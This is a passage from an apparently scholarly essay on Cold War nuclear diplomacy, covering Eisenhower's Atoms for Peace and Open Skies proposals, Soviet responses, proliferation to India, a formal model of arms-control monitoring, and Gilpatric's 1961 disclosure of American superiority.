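Members of the public could understand these comparisons, but a Soviet planner could not use them to work out the size of the American arsenal. If the first bombs were roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, the newer atomic bombs had the force of more than half a million tons of TNT. That figure is frightening, but it does not reveal how many such bombs the United States had.

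Eisenhower also admitted that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent a surprise attack from doing terrible damage, and that no amount of spending on defences could make a country's cities completely safe. A president who wanted only to intimidate Moscow would have had little reason to admit this. Soviet leaders could infer that he expected the United States to suffer badly in a nuclear war and therefore had good reason to avoid one.

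Other passages were less reassuring. Eisenhower said that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed services. He had said much the same to the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, at a meeting in Bermuda three days earlier, according to the Eisenhower Foundation. Churchill feared that if the United States used atomic weapons in Korea, it might start a wider war in which London could be destroyed. The Soviet Union probably found Eisenhower's position at least as alarming as America's closest ally did.

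### The offer

Eisenhower said that if he stopped after describing American power, he would be accepting that "two atomic colossi" must threaten each other indefinitely. He then made a four-step proposal.

1. The countries principally involved, including the Soviet Union, would hold private talks on the atomic arms race, as the General Assembly had suggested ten days earlier.
2. They would start giving uranium and fissile material, the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The talks would decide how much each country gave.
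3. The agency would store the material and protect it against seizure.
4. Experts would put it to use in medicine, farming and above all the generation of electricity for parts of the world that had too little.

The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower thought this was an advantage, because countries could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, an issue that had helped cause the 1946 talks to fail. Lilienthal's board had wanted an international agency to own countries' mines and plants, and Baruch had wanted it to punish violators. Eisenhower's agency would only need to look after the contributions it received.

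Eisenhower hoped the plan would eventually "begin to diminish the potential destructive power" of the world's stockpiles, since nobody would be able to use the nuclear material in the agency's store to make a bomb. But the proposal did not limit how much new material a country could produce, so a government could contribute every year while its arsenal continued to grow.

### Whether the offer was costly

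One of Eisenhower's reasons for the speech, according to his diary entry of 10 December 1953, was that the United States could give up more material than the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 1,000 units of bomb material and the Soviet Union has 100. If the United States gives 30 units and the Soviet Union gives 10, the United States has given three times as much. But it now has about 10.8 times as much material as the Soviet Union (970 units against 90), up from 10 times. The ratio shifts in favor of the United States whenever it gives less than ten times as much as the Soviet Union.

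This makes the offer a poor signal of good intentions, since a hostile United States would also have been glad to increase its lead while appearing generous. The panel's warning gave the United States another reason to make the offer. If the great danger was that the Soviets would eventually have enough bombs, any material they gave away would delay that, while the United States already had plenty. Soviet leaders could infer this reasoning without access to Eisenhower's diary.

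The first contributions were small, which weakened the signal further because, in Kydd's terms, the stakes were too low for others to tell a benign state from a hostile one. But their small size also made Eisenhower's plan practical. A contribution large enough to prove American goodwill would have required the inspection he was trying to avoid, and probably a harder fight in Congress.

American policy at the time made the contributions look even smaller. In October 1953 Eisenhower had approved a new defence strategy, the New Look, which relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union while cutting the cost of conventional forces. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions," according to Peter Lavoy's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, published by the Arms Control Association. Lavoy finds that the American stockpile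 grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 in Eisenhower's eight years in office, an average of six or seven a day. A few kilograms of uranium for an international agency could hardly have reassured the Soviet Union during such a buildup.

The United States gave up some things of value when it ended much of the secrecy around civilian nuclear technology and paid for reactors and training abroad. But it also had competitive reasons for doing this. Lavoy explains that American officials expected Moscow to soon offer peaceful nuclear help to poorer countries, and feared a Soviet propaganda victory if Washington had nothing to offer. A hostile United States that wanted influence in Asia would have shared the same technology.

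### The Soviet replies

The Soviet government answered on 21 December. According to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953), the American ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen, reported that the Soviet government had accepted the idea of an international agency but wanted a clearer account of the plan. It would also propose that the participants promise not to use atomic or other weapons of mass destruction. It called this promise the first important step towards abolishing atomic weapons and said strict international control would reinforce it.

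Each side would have given up little under its own offer. Eisenhower's might also have left the Soviet Union further behind. Moscow could make its promise easily because the Soviet Union had fewer bombs and a large army, but the promise would have forbidden the United States to carry out the threat on which the New Look depended. Inspectors also could not have checked the promise, because a country that meant to break it would look the same as one that meant to keep it until the day it attacked.

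Washington still pursued the talks. In *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (Dulles, 1953), a telegram of 29 December, Dulles asked Bohlen to tell Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he would welcome an early discussion of when and how to hold them. When Dulles and Molotov met in Berlin, Molotov gave him a draft of the declaration against using nuclear weapons, which called on other countries to join. Dulles reported on 31 January that he had passed copies to the French and British foreign ministers. Washington and Moscow exchanged notes for months and agreed in September 1954 to publish them.

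Molotov also warned the Americans that power reactors make bomb material. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel. Spreading reactors around the world would therefore spread the means of making weapons, even if all the material in the agency's store stayed in civilian use.

He may have raised this partly to slow an American success, but he was right. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had made the same point to the American government in 1946, when it called peaceful and military development largely "interchangeable and interdependent." Eisenhower had dropped the report's remedy, international ownership, to make his plan easier to accept. The Soviet Union later ignored its own warning and, according to the nuclear trade journal NEI Magazine, exported more than 11 tons of highly enriched uranium under a similar programme.

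It is hard to tell whether the disclosures frightened Moscow. A CIA (1953) analysis of Soviet broadcasts, written two weeks after the speech, found that Soviet propaganda handled atomic weapons with extreme caution and had said very little about them in the month before the speech. The analysts thought this might reflect Soviet leaders' fear of the bomb. If so, Eisenhower was telling them about a danger that already worried them. In any case, the Soviet Union was giving high priority to building weapons, and nothing in its replies suggests that the speech changed its course.

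### The agency and the price of sharing

The United Nations unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957, according to Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech*. It was meant to promote peaceful nuclear energy and discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union never made the joint contributions of fissile material that Eisenhower had proposed, an opinion article in Persuasion reports. Those contributions might have reduced their arsenals.

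The sharing of technology went much further, and the United States did not wait for the agency. In August 1954 Congress changed the law to let American companies export nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Within a year of the speech, Lavoy writes, the United States had begun training foreign scientists, declassified hundreds of studies and made nuclear cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. According to NEI Magazine, American programmes eventually sent over 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries.

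India's case shows what could go wrong. In February 1955 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sold India ten tons of heavy water for Cirus, a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply. Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor so that it can run on natural uranium, which is difficult to enrich. American officials were so anxious to keep India from moving closer to the Soviet bloc that they offered the heavy water four years before the reactor was finished.

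American officials also had warnings about India. In January 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. That May he asked for a power reactor without essential safeguards, calling such safeguards an insult to India's peaceful intentions. The United States refused both requests, but Lavoy finds that its officials never suspected Bhabha of wanting a bomb. In September 1955, however, the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had some plutonium.

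India made plutonium in the Cirus reactor and used it in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. It called the test a peaceful explosion, so it could claim to have kept its word. American rules ordinarily required countries to send used fuel to the United States for processing and to accept inspection, but Washington did not enforce them strictly, and other suppliers asked for even less. American help made India's nuclear research cheaper and quicker, but India would probably have pursued it anyway, since Bhabha needed no persuading and Canada was supplying the reactor.

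Critics sometimes blame the programme for too much. The article in Persuasion lists Russia and Britain among the countries that used peaceful nuclear plants to make bombs, but both had tested bombs before Eisenhower spoke. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann was more careful in *Atomic Assistance* (2012). He compared many countries and found that those given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons later, especially if they faced military threats. Part of this link may run in the other direction, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Bhabha's requests could fit either explanation.

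Lavoy accepts that the programme helped weapons spread, and names Israel, India and Pakistan as countries that diverted American help to military uses. He also credits it with the IAEA, the idea of safeguards on nuclear exports and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, all of which contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He argues that these later helped to detect and stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. But by his account, American promotion had created the interest in nuclear research in Argentina and Brazil, so the safeguards there were partly correcting a problem that the sharing had caused.

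### Propaganda, reassurance or both

Kenneth Osgood, a historian of American propaganda, treats Atoms for Peace in *Total Cold War* (2006) as part of a psychological warfare campaign that directed public attention to the peaceful uses of the atom while the United States built up its arsenal. By February 1954 the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated how agencies carried out national security policy, had drafted a plan to promote the proposal at home and abroad (Eisenhower Foundation, *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, 1954). This publicity does not prove that the offer was insincere, since a sincere government would also want people to hear about it.

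Chernus goes further, arguing in *Apocalypse Management* that Eisenhower never sought a genuine reconciliation with the Soviet Union because he always assumed that the United States would face an enemy bent on destroying it. In *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, he treats the speech as an act of policy in its own right, meant to help the United States manage threats around the world. His evidence about Operation Candor is strong. The administration had decided against any serious disarmament proposal, and its planners wanted to prepare Americans for a long struggle. But the documents he cites for that decision date from May and June 1953, before Eisenhower thought of the pool, so they show why the administration wanted a speech about atomic danger but cannot settle why Eisenhower added an offer to it.

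Issues in Science and Technology's *Atoms for Peace after 50 Years* gives a more favourable account, in which Eisenhower saw a chance to engage Moscow after Stalin's death and the armistice in Korea. Dulles's request for early talks supports this view, as does the fact that Eisenhower left out worldwide inspection. The Soviets had resisted inspection, so he could have demanded it if he had only wanted them to refuse. In a memorandum to Jackson on 31 December, which the Eisenhower Foundation titles *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* (1953), he supported starting work on the plan at once but was much less sure about nuclear disarmament.

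The most plausible reading is that Eisenhower meant the offer and also expected to gain from it if Moscow refused. In September 1953 his national security adviser, Robert Cutler, wrote that a broader set of peace proposals then under discussion was valuable less because Moscow might accept them than because the United States could adopt a new policy once Moscow had refused. That month Eisenhower told Dulles that leaders who knew how destructive these weapons were, and still declined an honest effort at international control, "must be fairly assumed to be contemplating their aggressive use." He even wondered whether the United States might one day have a duty to start a war at the best moment, although historians generally agree that he rejected the idea.

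An offer made in this spirit also tests the rival's intentions, but this one was a poor test because a refusal would have had two plausible explanations. The Soviet Union might have been planning a war, or it might not have wanted to give up scarce material while the United States kept ten times as much. In September, Eisenhower's reasoning did not allow for the second explanation, though his own diary entry in December shows why a frightened Soviet government might have refused for that reason.

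## Open Skies, from the 1955 proposal to the 1992 treaty

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments." Under the plan, soon known as Open Skies, each country would also let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower had paired a disclosure with a separate offer. This time the disclosure itself was supposed to reassure, because a country that could watch its rival's airfields would know that no surprise attack was on the way.

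### A proposal to test Moscow

Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, had gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia to develop ideas for the summit. According to Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990), they believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military strength but might lose its lead over the next five years. They wanted a proposal that would show whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament, and they decided to ask for inspection because no arms agreement would be worth much without it. Max Millikan of MIT suggested inspecting from the air, an idea he had heard at an arms control session in Cambridge.

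The panel's report of 10 June recommended a mutual inspection agreement that would not, at first, limit any weapons. If the Soviet Union accepted, Washington would learn a great deal about a country it could barely observe, and if not, Washington could begin a major programme of military spending to keep the US lead. *Critique of the Quantico Papers* (Taquey, 1955) quoted the panel's aim as winning "genuine concessions without sacrifice of deterrent strength."

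Others in the government thought the panel too trusting. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Corso rejected its premise that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength. The panel had written that trust was essential to any system of arms control. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, replied that Communists could not be trusted as long as they were Communists.

Dulles hesitated for a different reason, worrying that the United States might propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it later. He changed his mind once he saw that the plan offered "drama and substance" at no risk. Nobody argued against it when the delegation met on the evening of 20 July, according to a participant's account printed in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*. The delegation mostly debated whether the president should present it alone or within a longer statement on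 disarmament.

Eisenhower also thought the United States had nothing to lose. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955) records him telling the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that the Russians already knew where American installations were. The US government's published history of the atomic bomb had included a plan of Hanford, where the country made its plutonium.

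### The conversation at the buffet

Eisenhower later recalled that Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told the conference the proposal seemed to have real merit. At a buffet that evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, disagreed. Ambassador Bohlen (1955) wrote in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* that the Soviet reaction was "100 percent negative."

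Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had. He argued that the right way to reduce tension was to reduce weapons, and that this plan would leave existing weapons in place and even allow more. Eisenhower answered that he wanted a concrete first step that would relieve people's fear of surprise attack. He then told Marshal Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Both Soviet leaders agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would confirm that neither country meant to fight.

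His example did not help his case, because Zhukov had wanted such photographs to attack. A peacetime photograph of an airfield is just as useful to a bomber crew if war comes a month later.

Khrushchev also said he was convinced the president was sincere. He may only have been polite, but even if he believed it, he had good reason to refuse, because Eisenhower would leave office by 1961 at the latest and the photographs would stay in American files. In his memoirs, Eisenhower remembered Khrushchev calling the idea a bald espionage plot against the Soviet Union. In Bohlen's milder record, Khrushchev spoke of the intelligence services of both countries.

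### Moscow's conditions

The public refusal came more gradually. On 4 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that both countries were large enough to hide anything they liked from the cameras. Khrushchev had made the opposite complaint, that the flights would reveal too much.

American officials presented a detailed plan to a United Nations disarmament subcommittee at the end of August. Each side would list its military factories and the strength, command structure and location of its forces. The two governments would exchange the same kinds of information at the same time, and observers on the ground would check it. Flights would be unlimited, but each would carry an official of the host country.

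On 19 September, Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but that all states should give it to an international body. He also pointed out that the plan did not cover forces outside the two countries. This objection was reasonable, because the United States had bases around the Soviet Union. Washington soon offered to include bases abroad. Eisenhower replied from his sickbed in October that he was encouraged and hoped for agreement, though "not as a cure-all" (Eisenhower, 1955, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*).

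Molotov then said he would accept aerial photography only in the final stage of a programme that reduced armaments and banned atomic weapons, a condition the United States could not meet. Both governments had already admitted that nobody could enforce such a ban, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) pointed out, so the programme would never have reached its final stage.

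The same article, in a magazine close to the US Air Force, also blamed Washington. In 1952 the United States had proposed limiting itself, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 million and 1.5 million troops each, expecting the Communists to refuse. In May 1955 the Soviets accepted the 1.5 million figure. The United States then suspended its earlier disarmament positions and insisted on inspection first, calling Open Skies the gateway to disarmament. It could not explain what disarmament would follow because the Pentagon, the State Department and the president's disarmament adviser did not agree. The Soviets accused the Americans of wanting control without disarmament, and the British and French governments privately largely agreed.

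Publicity made the problem worse. Washington had committed the president's prestige to the plan and campaigned for it around the world, so Moscow could see how badly the Americans wanted it and demanded more in return for agreeing.

The Soviet government did soften its position on some points. In February 1956 Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower again and dropped the reference to the final stage. On 17 November Bulganin offered to consider aerial photography in Europe to a depth of 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The zone would have included East Germany and Poland but almost none of the Soviet Union.

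During 1957 the two sides argued about which zones would count as equal. Moscow suggested opening 7,129,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory in the east and 7,063,000 of American territory in the west. The areas were similar in size, but a Siberian forest might have very few bases or factories. In August the Western powers offered to open all of the United States and Canada in return for all of the Soviet Union, or to open only the Arctic. Both options included a zone in Europe. The Soviets called the offer a trick to prepare for aggressive war. When the United States proposed an Arctic zone to the UN Security Council in 1958, ten of the eleven members voted in favour and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

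### Why equal openness was an unequal burden

Open Skies would have placed the same duties on both countries, but the Soviet Union had much more secrecy to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that anyone could photograph 99 percent of American territory from a hired private plane, and assumed that the Russians had done so long before. American aircraft could not fly far past the Soviet border without being attacked, and camera balloons drifted with the wind.

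The Soviet Union was also hiding weakness. Khrushchev claimed in these years to have many intercontinental missiles, and regular photographs would have let Washington check. It had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied partly on American uncertainty about where they were. An attacker that knew where every Soviet bomber base was might hope to destroy the bombers on the ground.

The fear had some basis in American policy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that American defence depended on being able to strike first in a war, and hard enough to prevent a massive Soviet reply. Good photographs of Soviet bases would have made that strategy easier to carry out. Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower as saying that overflights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians." He also reports that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded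 the American bomber force, thought he could launch a surprise attack however many Soviet planes were watching.

If LeMay was right, the offer revealed little about American intentions. A United States planning an attack would have wanted the photographs even more than a peaceful one, and would have given up almost nothing to get them. The Soviet Union would have given up a great deal by accepting, so its acceptance would have revealed much more about its intentions.

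### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that any arms control deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be thorough enough that each side would probably catch the other cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side could gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. For example, inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to destroy the base. If every form of inspection that is thorough enough also reveals too much, the two sides will keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

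In their model, a state under an arms limit decides in each period whether to arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that the attempt succeeds, which the rival always notices, and τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The state then loses the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If those benefits are worth *S*, the new weapons would be worth *G* and the attempt costs *k*, the state keeps its word (leaving aside a discount for delay) when

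[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose λ is 0.1, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, so the state expects to gain 5 by cheating, and suppose the deal creates benefits of 20. If inspection would improve the inspector's prospects in a war or an arms race, the inspector must keep a share of the 20 worth at least as much as that improvement, or it would do better to break the deal. The inspected state gets the rest. The figures below are invented, and this treatment of inspection simplifies the model, but they show why more inspection can make a deal less workable.

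| Monitoring | Chance of detection (τ) | Military gain to the inspector | Benefits left for the inspected state | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies only | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 3.8 | No |
| Limited inspection | 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Inspection anywhere, at any time | 1.0 | 18 | 2 | 2 | No |

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several real negotiations. While the United States was trying to overthrow him, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. American officials took this as proof that he was hiding weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that they would expose its own secrets. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower checks instead, including a sensor at a missile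 factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Open Skies resembled the last row of the table because it would have allowed unlimited flights. It also lacked most of the benefits that a deal depends on. Under an arms limit, the Soviet Union would have exposed its bases in return for fewer American bombers. Eisenhower instead offered protection from surprise attack, which LeMay did not think he could provide, and a promise to discuss reductions later.

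The theory is less good at explaining how governments judge the danger. In the 1980s Soviet political leaders concluded that their military resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The Soviets may have had similar motives in 1955. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that they also wanted to keep their forced labour camps out of the aerial photographs.

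### The U-2

In November 1954, eight months before Geneva, Eisenhower had approved the secret development of the U-2, a spy plane that could fly at 70,000 feet. It first flew in August 1955, within weeks of his speech. The United States would soon be able to fly over the Soviet Union even if Moscow rejected his proposal.

The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*. American officials hoped radar would miss it, but the Soviets tracked the flights. They said little in public because complaining would have revealed that they could not shoot the planes down. They shot one down on 1 May 1960 and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Washington claimed he had been studying the weather, but had to abandon that story when Khrushchev produced him alive. Eisenhower then admitted that he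 had known about the whole programme and said such flights were necessary without an Open Skies agreement. He refused to apologise, and the Soviet delegation left a summit in Paris just before it was due to begin.

Soviet radar had not yet detected a U-2 in 1955, so the U-2 flights cannot explain the Soviet refusal that year. They probably did more harm to the later offers. When the United Nations voted on the Arctic zone in 1958, Soviet leaders had known for almost two years that the Americans were already making, without permission, the kind of flights they were requesting at the United Nations. The Soviet Union had no comparable plane flying over the United States, so the flights also lacked the equality that Eisenhower had promised.

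Eisenhower risked war to photograph Soviet territory from the air, which suggests that he wanted more than propaganda from Open Skies and really did want to know whether the Soviets were preparing an attack. But Moscow could observe only that American planes were mapping its territory, and the United States would have sent the same planes if it had been choosing targets.

### A sincere offer or a contest over transparency

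Newspapers disagreed about Eisenhower's motives from the start, as Time's *Ike's Proposal* shows. London's News Chronicle thought he was "truly saying what he deeply felt." The Chicago Tribune thought he had made the offer so that the Soviets would reject it, proving Russian insincerity "by demonstrating our own insincerity." James Reston of the New York Times noted that the plan was illegal under American law and that Eisenhower had apparently not explored it with congressional leaders.

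Walt Rostow, who chaired the Quantico panel, defended the proposal in his 1982 book *Open Skies* as a serious attempt to make arms control possible, and also as a psychological victory for the United States. He was judging his own work, but later American conduct gives him some support. The United States drew up procedures for the flights, proposed a trial area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, and in 1956 stopped demanding that inspection come before any other step.

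The political scientist James Marquardt sees Open Skies more as part of a contest over transparency, in which the United States pressed its advantage as an open society over the closed Soviet Union. Trachtenberg goes further and calls Eisenhower's arms control policy a charade for world opinion, arguing that the administration expected the Soviets to refuse and had little interest in proposals they could accept. He adds that the best study of the subject, Charles Appleby's 1987 dissertation, takes the policy much more seriously.

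There is strong evidence that American leaders knew the offer favoured them and doubted that the Soviets would accept it, but it does not show that Eisenhower would have backed out if they had accepted. He told Eden in private that he would gladly let the Soviets watch American war games, and he had no need to say this for effect. As a test of Soviet aims, though, the Quantico panel's plan had the same flaw as Atoms for Peace, because a frightened Soviet Union would have refused as readily as an aggressive one.

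### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test how far Mikhail Gorbachev's new openness went. Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Ottawa in February 1990. The talks soon stalled over Soviet demands to keep some areas closed and to limit the cameras. Talks resumed after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Governments signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it took effect in 2002.

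| | American plan of 1955 | Treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and the Soviet Union | Countries in Europe and North America and Russia, 34 by 2020 |
| Flights | Unlimited | Annual quotas: up to 42 over the United States, 42 over Russia and Belarus together, and fewer over smaller countries |
| Aircraft | The photographing side's own | The photographing side's own, unless the host insists on supplying one |
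| Equipment | Whatever each side chose | Four agreed types of sensor, with limits on how much detail they could record |
| Pictures | The photographing side keeps them | The host receives a copy, and any other member can buy one |
| Areas covered | The whole of both countries | The whole of every country, with exceptions only for flight safety |

A member had to give 72 hours' notice before arriving and then submit its route 24 hours before the flight. Experts from the host country could examine the plane and its cameras beforehand, and flew with the crew. The best photographs could show objects about 30 centimetres across, which was enough to tell a tank from a truck but much less detail than a spy satellite could capture.

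Satellites had changed the problem more than anything else. By 1992 each superpower had been photographing the other from orbit for about thirty years, so a plane with an ordinary camera revealed little new. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the extra military gain from inspection had become small. They also credit satellites with making the first agreement on strategic missiles possible in 1972, because each side could count the other's silos without its permission. Flights under the 1992 treaty mattered most to countries such as Poland and Canada, which had no spy satellites and could now get their own pictures.

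The treaty also addressed two of Moscow's old complaints. It covered American bases in Europe, and it followed agreements in 1990 and 1991 to cut conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons, so it no longer amounted to control without disarmament.

Russia, however, had more weakness to expose in 1992 than the Soviet Union had in 1955. Its leaders differed from their Soviet predecessors in how they thought others would use the pictures. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic upheaval can make such agreements possible, because states that used to expect deception become less certain that a rival in transition will deceive them, and will take a calculated risk if the inspection is intensive. The timing fits this argument, since the talks stalled in 1990 and succeeded as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

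### The two withdrawals

Members flew more than 1,500 missions under the treaty. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave, and it left on 22 November. The administration accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Russia had also refused flights near its border with the breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it had blocked one over a large military exercise. Russia replied that the Kaliningrad limit was legal and that a long Polish flight had disrupted civilian air traffic. American officials also said Moscow might be using its pictures to choose targets among American and European infrastructure. The Soviets had made much the same objection to Eisenhower's plan.

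Many European governments regretted the US decision to leave, although they shared its complaints about Russian restrictions. The United States could do without the treaty's flights because its satellites took better pictures. Its allies lost a partner in the treaty, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists among the arrangements that made East–West competition more stable and predictable.

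Russia announced in January 2021 that it would also leave the treaty. It had asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States, and that Russian planes could still fly over American bases in Europe. It said it had not received satisfactory assurances. Without them, the United States could still see pictures of Russia while its own territory stayed closed to Russian flights. The Biden administration told Russia in May that it would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

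## The Kennedy administration, 1961–63: superiority announced, then restraint offered

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. Twenty months later, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none. Gilpatric had disclosed American strength with almost no reassurance, whereas Kennedy offered reassurance and disclosed little that was new. Moscow responded very differently to the two speeches, but the Cuban missile crisis came between them, which makes it much harder to attribute the difference to the speeches themselves.

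### What Gilpatric revealed

Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev had tried hard to make Americans believe it. Gilpatric recalled in an interview with WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 he and Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, had found that the United States was ahead. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House. He, Gilpatric and their colleague Paul Nitze then publicized the finding in speeches that culminated at Hot Springs. By then American analysts had satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites, and in September they estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

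The immediate reason for the speech was Berlin. In June Khrushchev had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have let it close the Western powers' routes to West Berlin. If he thought Washington believed his boasts about missiles, he might expect it to give way. Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow over access to Berlin and the other concerned the NATO allies.

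Gilpatric was much more specific than Eisenhower had been in 1953. The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* mention 600 heavy bombers and many more medium ones that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight. He put the total number of aircraft, missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the tens of thousands, with more than one warhead for each. He also listed planned increases, including faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more Minuteman missiles.

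He gave no figure for Soviet forces and did not explain how he knew they were weaker. According to a news report in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*, he said only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts. The United States gained politically by announcing its conclusion while protecting the satellites that had produced it, a compromise one would expect from Green and Long's account of when states reveal secrets.

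Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, so the speech probably did little to change his estimate of the balance. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, argued in his memoir *To Move a Nation* (1967) that the frightening news was that the Americans knew too. Khrushchev had been using an imaginary missile force to pressure the West, and he could no longer do so.

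The speech contained one sentence of reassurance, that the United States "does not seek to resolve disputes by violence." Gilpatric could have said this whatever the United States intended, and he then warned that if Soviet interference with American rights led to war, the United States did not intend to lose. His main claim was about retaliation, but a force that could do so much damage after absorbing an attack could do even more by attacking first, and the Soviet Union would then have little left with which to reply. Soviet leaders could worry about this without knowing that American officials had discussed it. The American Prospect published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a pre-emptive strike. Some of them apparently believed that the United States would have a large enough lead in missiles to carry one out successfully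 in late 1963.

The administration had some reassuring steps to point to. At the time of the Hot Springs disclosure, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Hoover Institution dates to 26 September 1961, was less than four weeks old, and Kennedy had told the United Nations on 25 September that he wanted to challenge the Soviet Union to a "peace race." Nobody connected these steps to the disclosure. In early November the National Security Council received the *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council* (Smith, 1961) with a draft presidential statement attached. The draft repeated the claim that the United States had not lost its military lead.

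### Khrushchev's response and the missiles in Cuba

The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing on 1 September, seven weeks before Gilpatric spoke, ending a pause that both countries had observed since 1958. On 17 October, four days before the speech, Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that the series would end with a bomb of 50 megatons, equal to 50 million tons of TNT. He also dropped his deadline for a treaty on Berlin. The speech therefore could not have prompted his retreat over the deadline or his decision to test the giant bomb, which exploded on 30 October. Khrushchev's defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied directly to Gilpatric on 23 October, telling the congress that the American threat did not frighten the Soviet Union.

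In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Michael Beschloss suggests in *The Crisis Years* (1991) that the Gilpatric speech contributed to this decision by publicly humiliating Khrushchev and putting him under pressure to restore his position. He could do so cheaply with weapons the Soviet Union already had. Its hundreds of medium-range missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet soil, but they could from Cuba, 90 miles away. In his memoirs Khrushchev said the missiles would have equalised the balance of power, although he insisted that his main aim was to protect Cuba.

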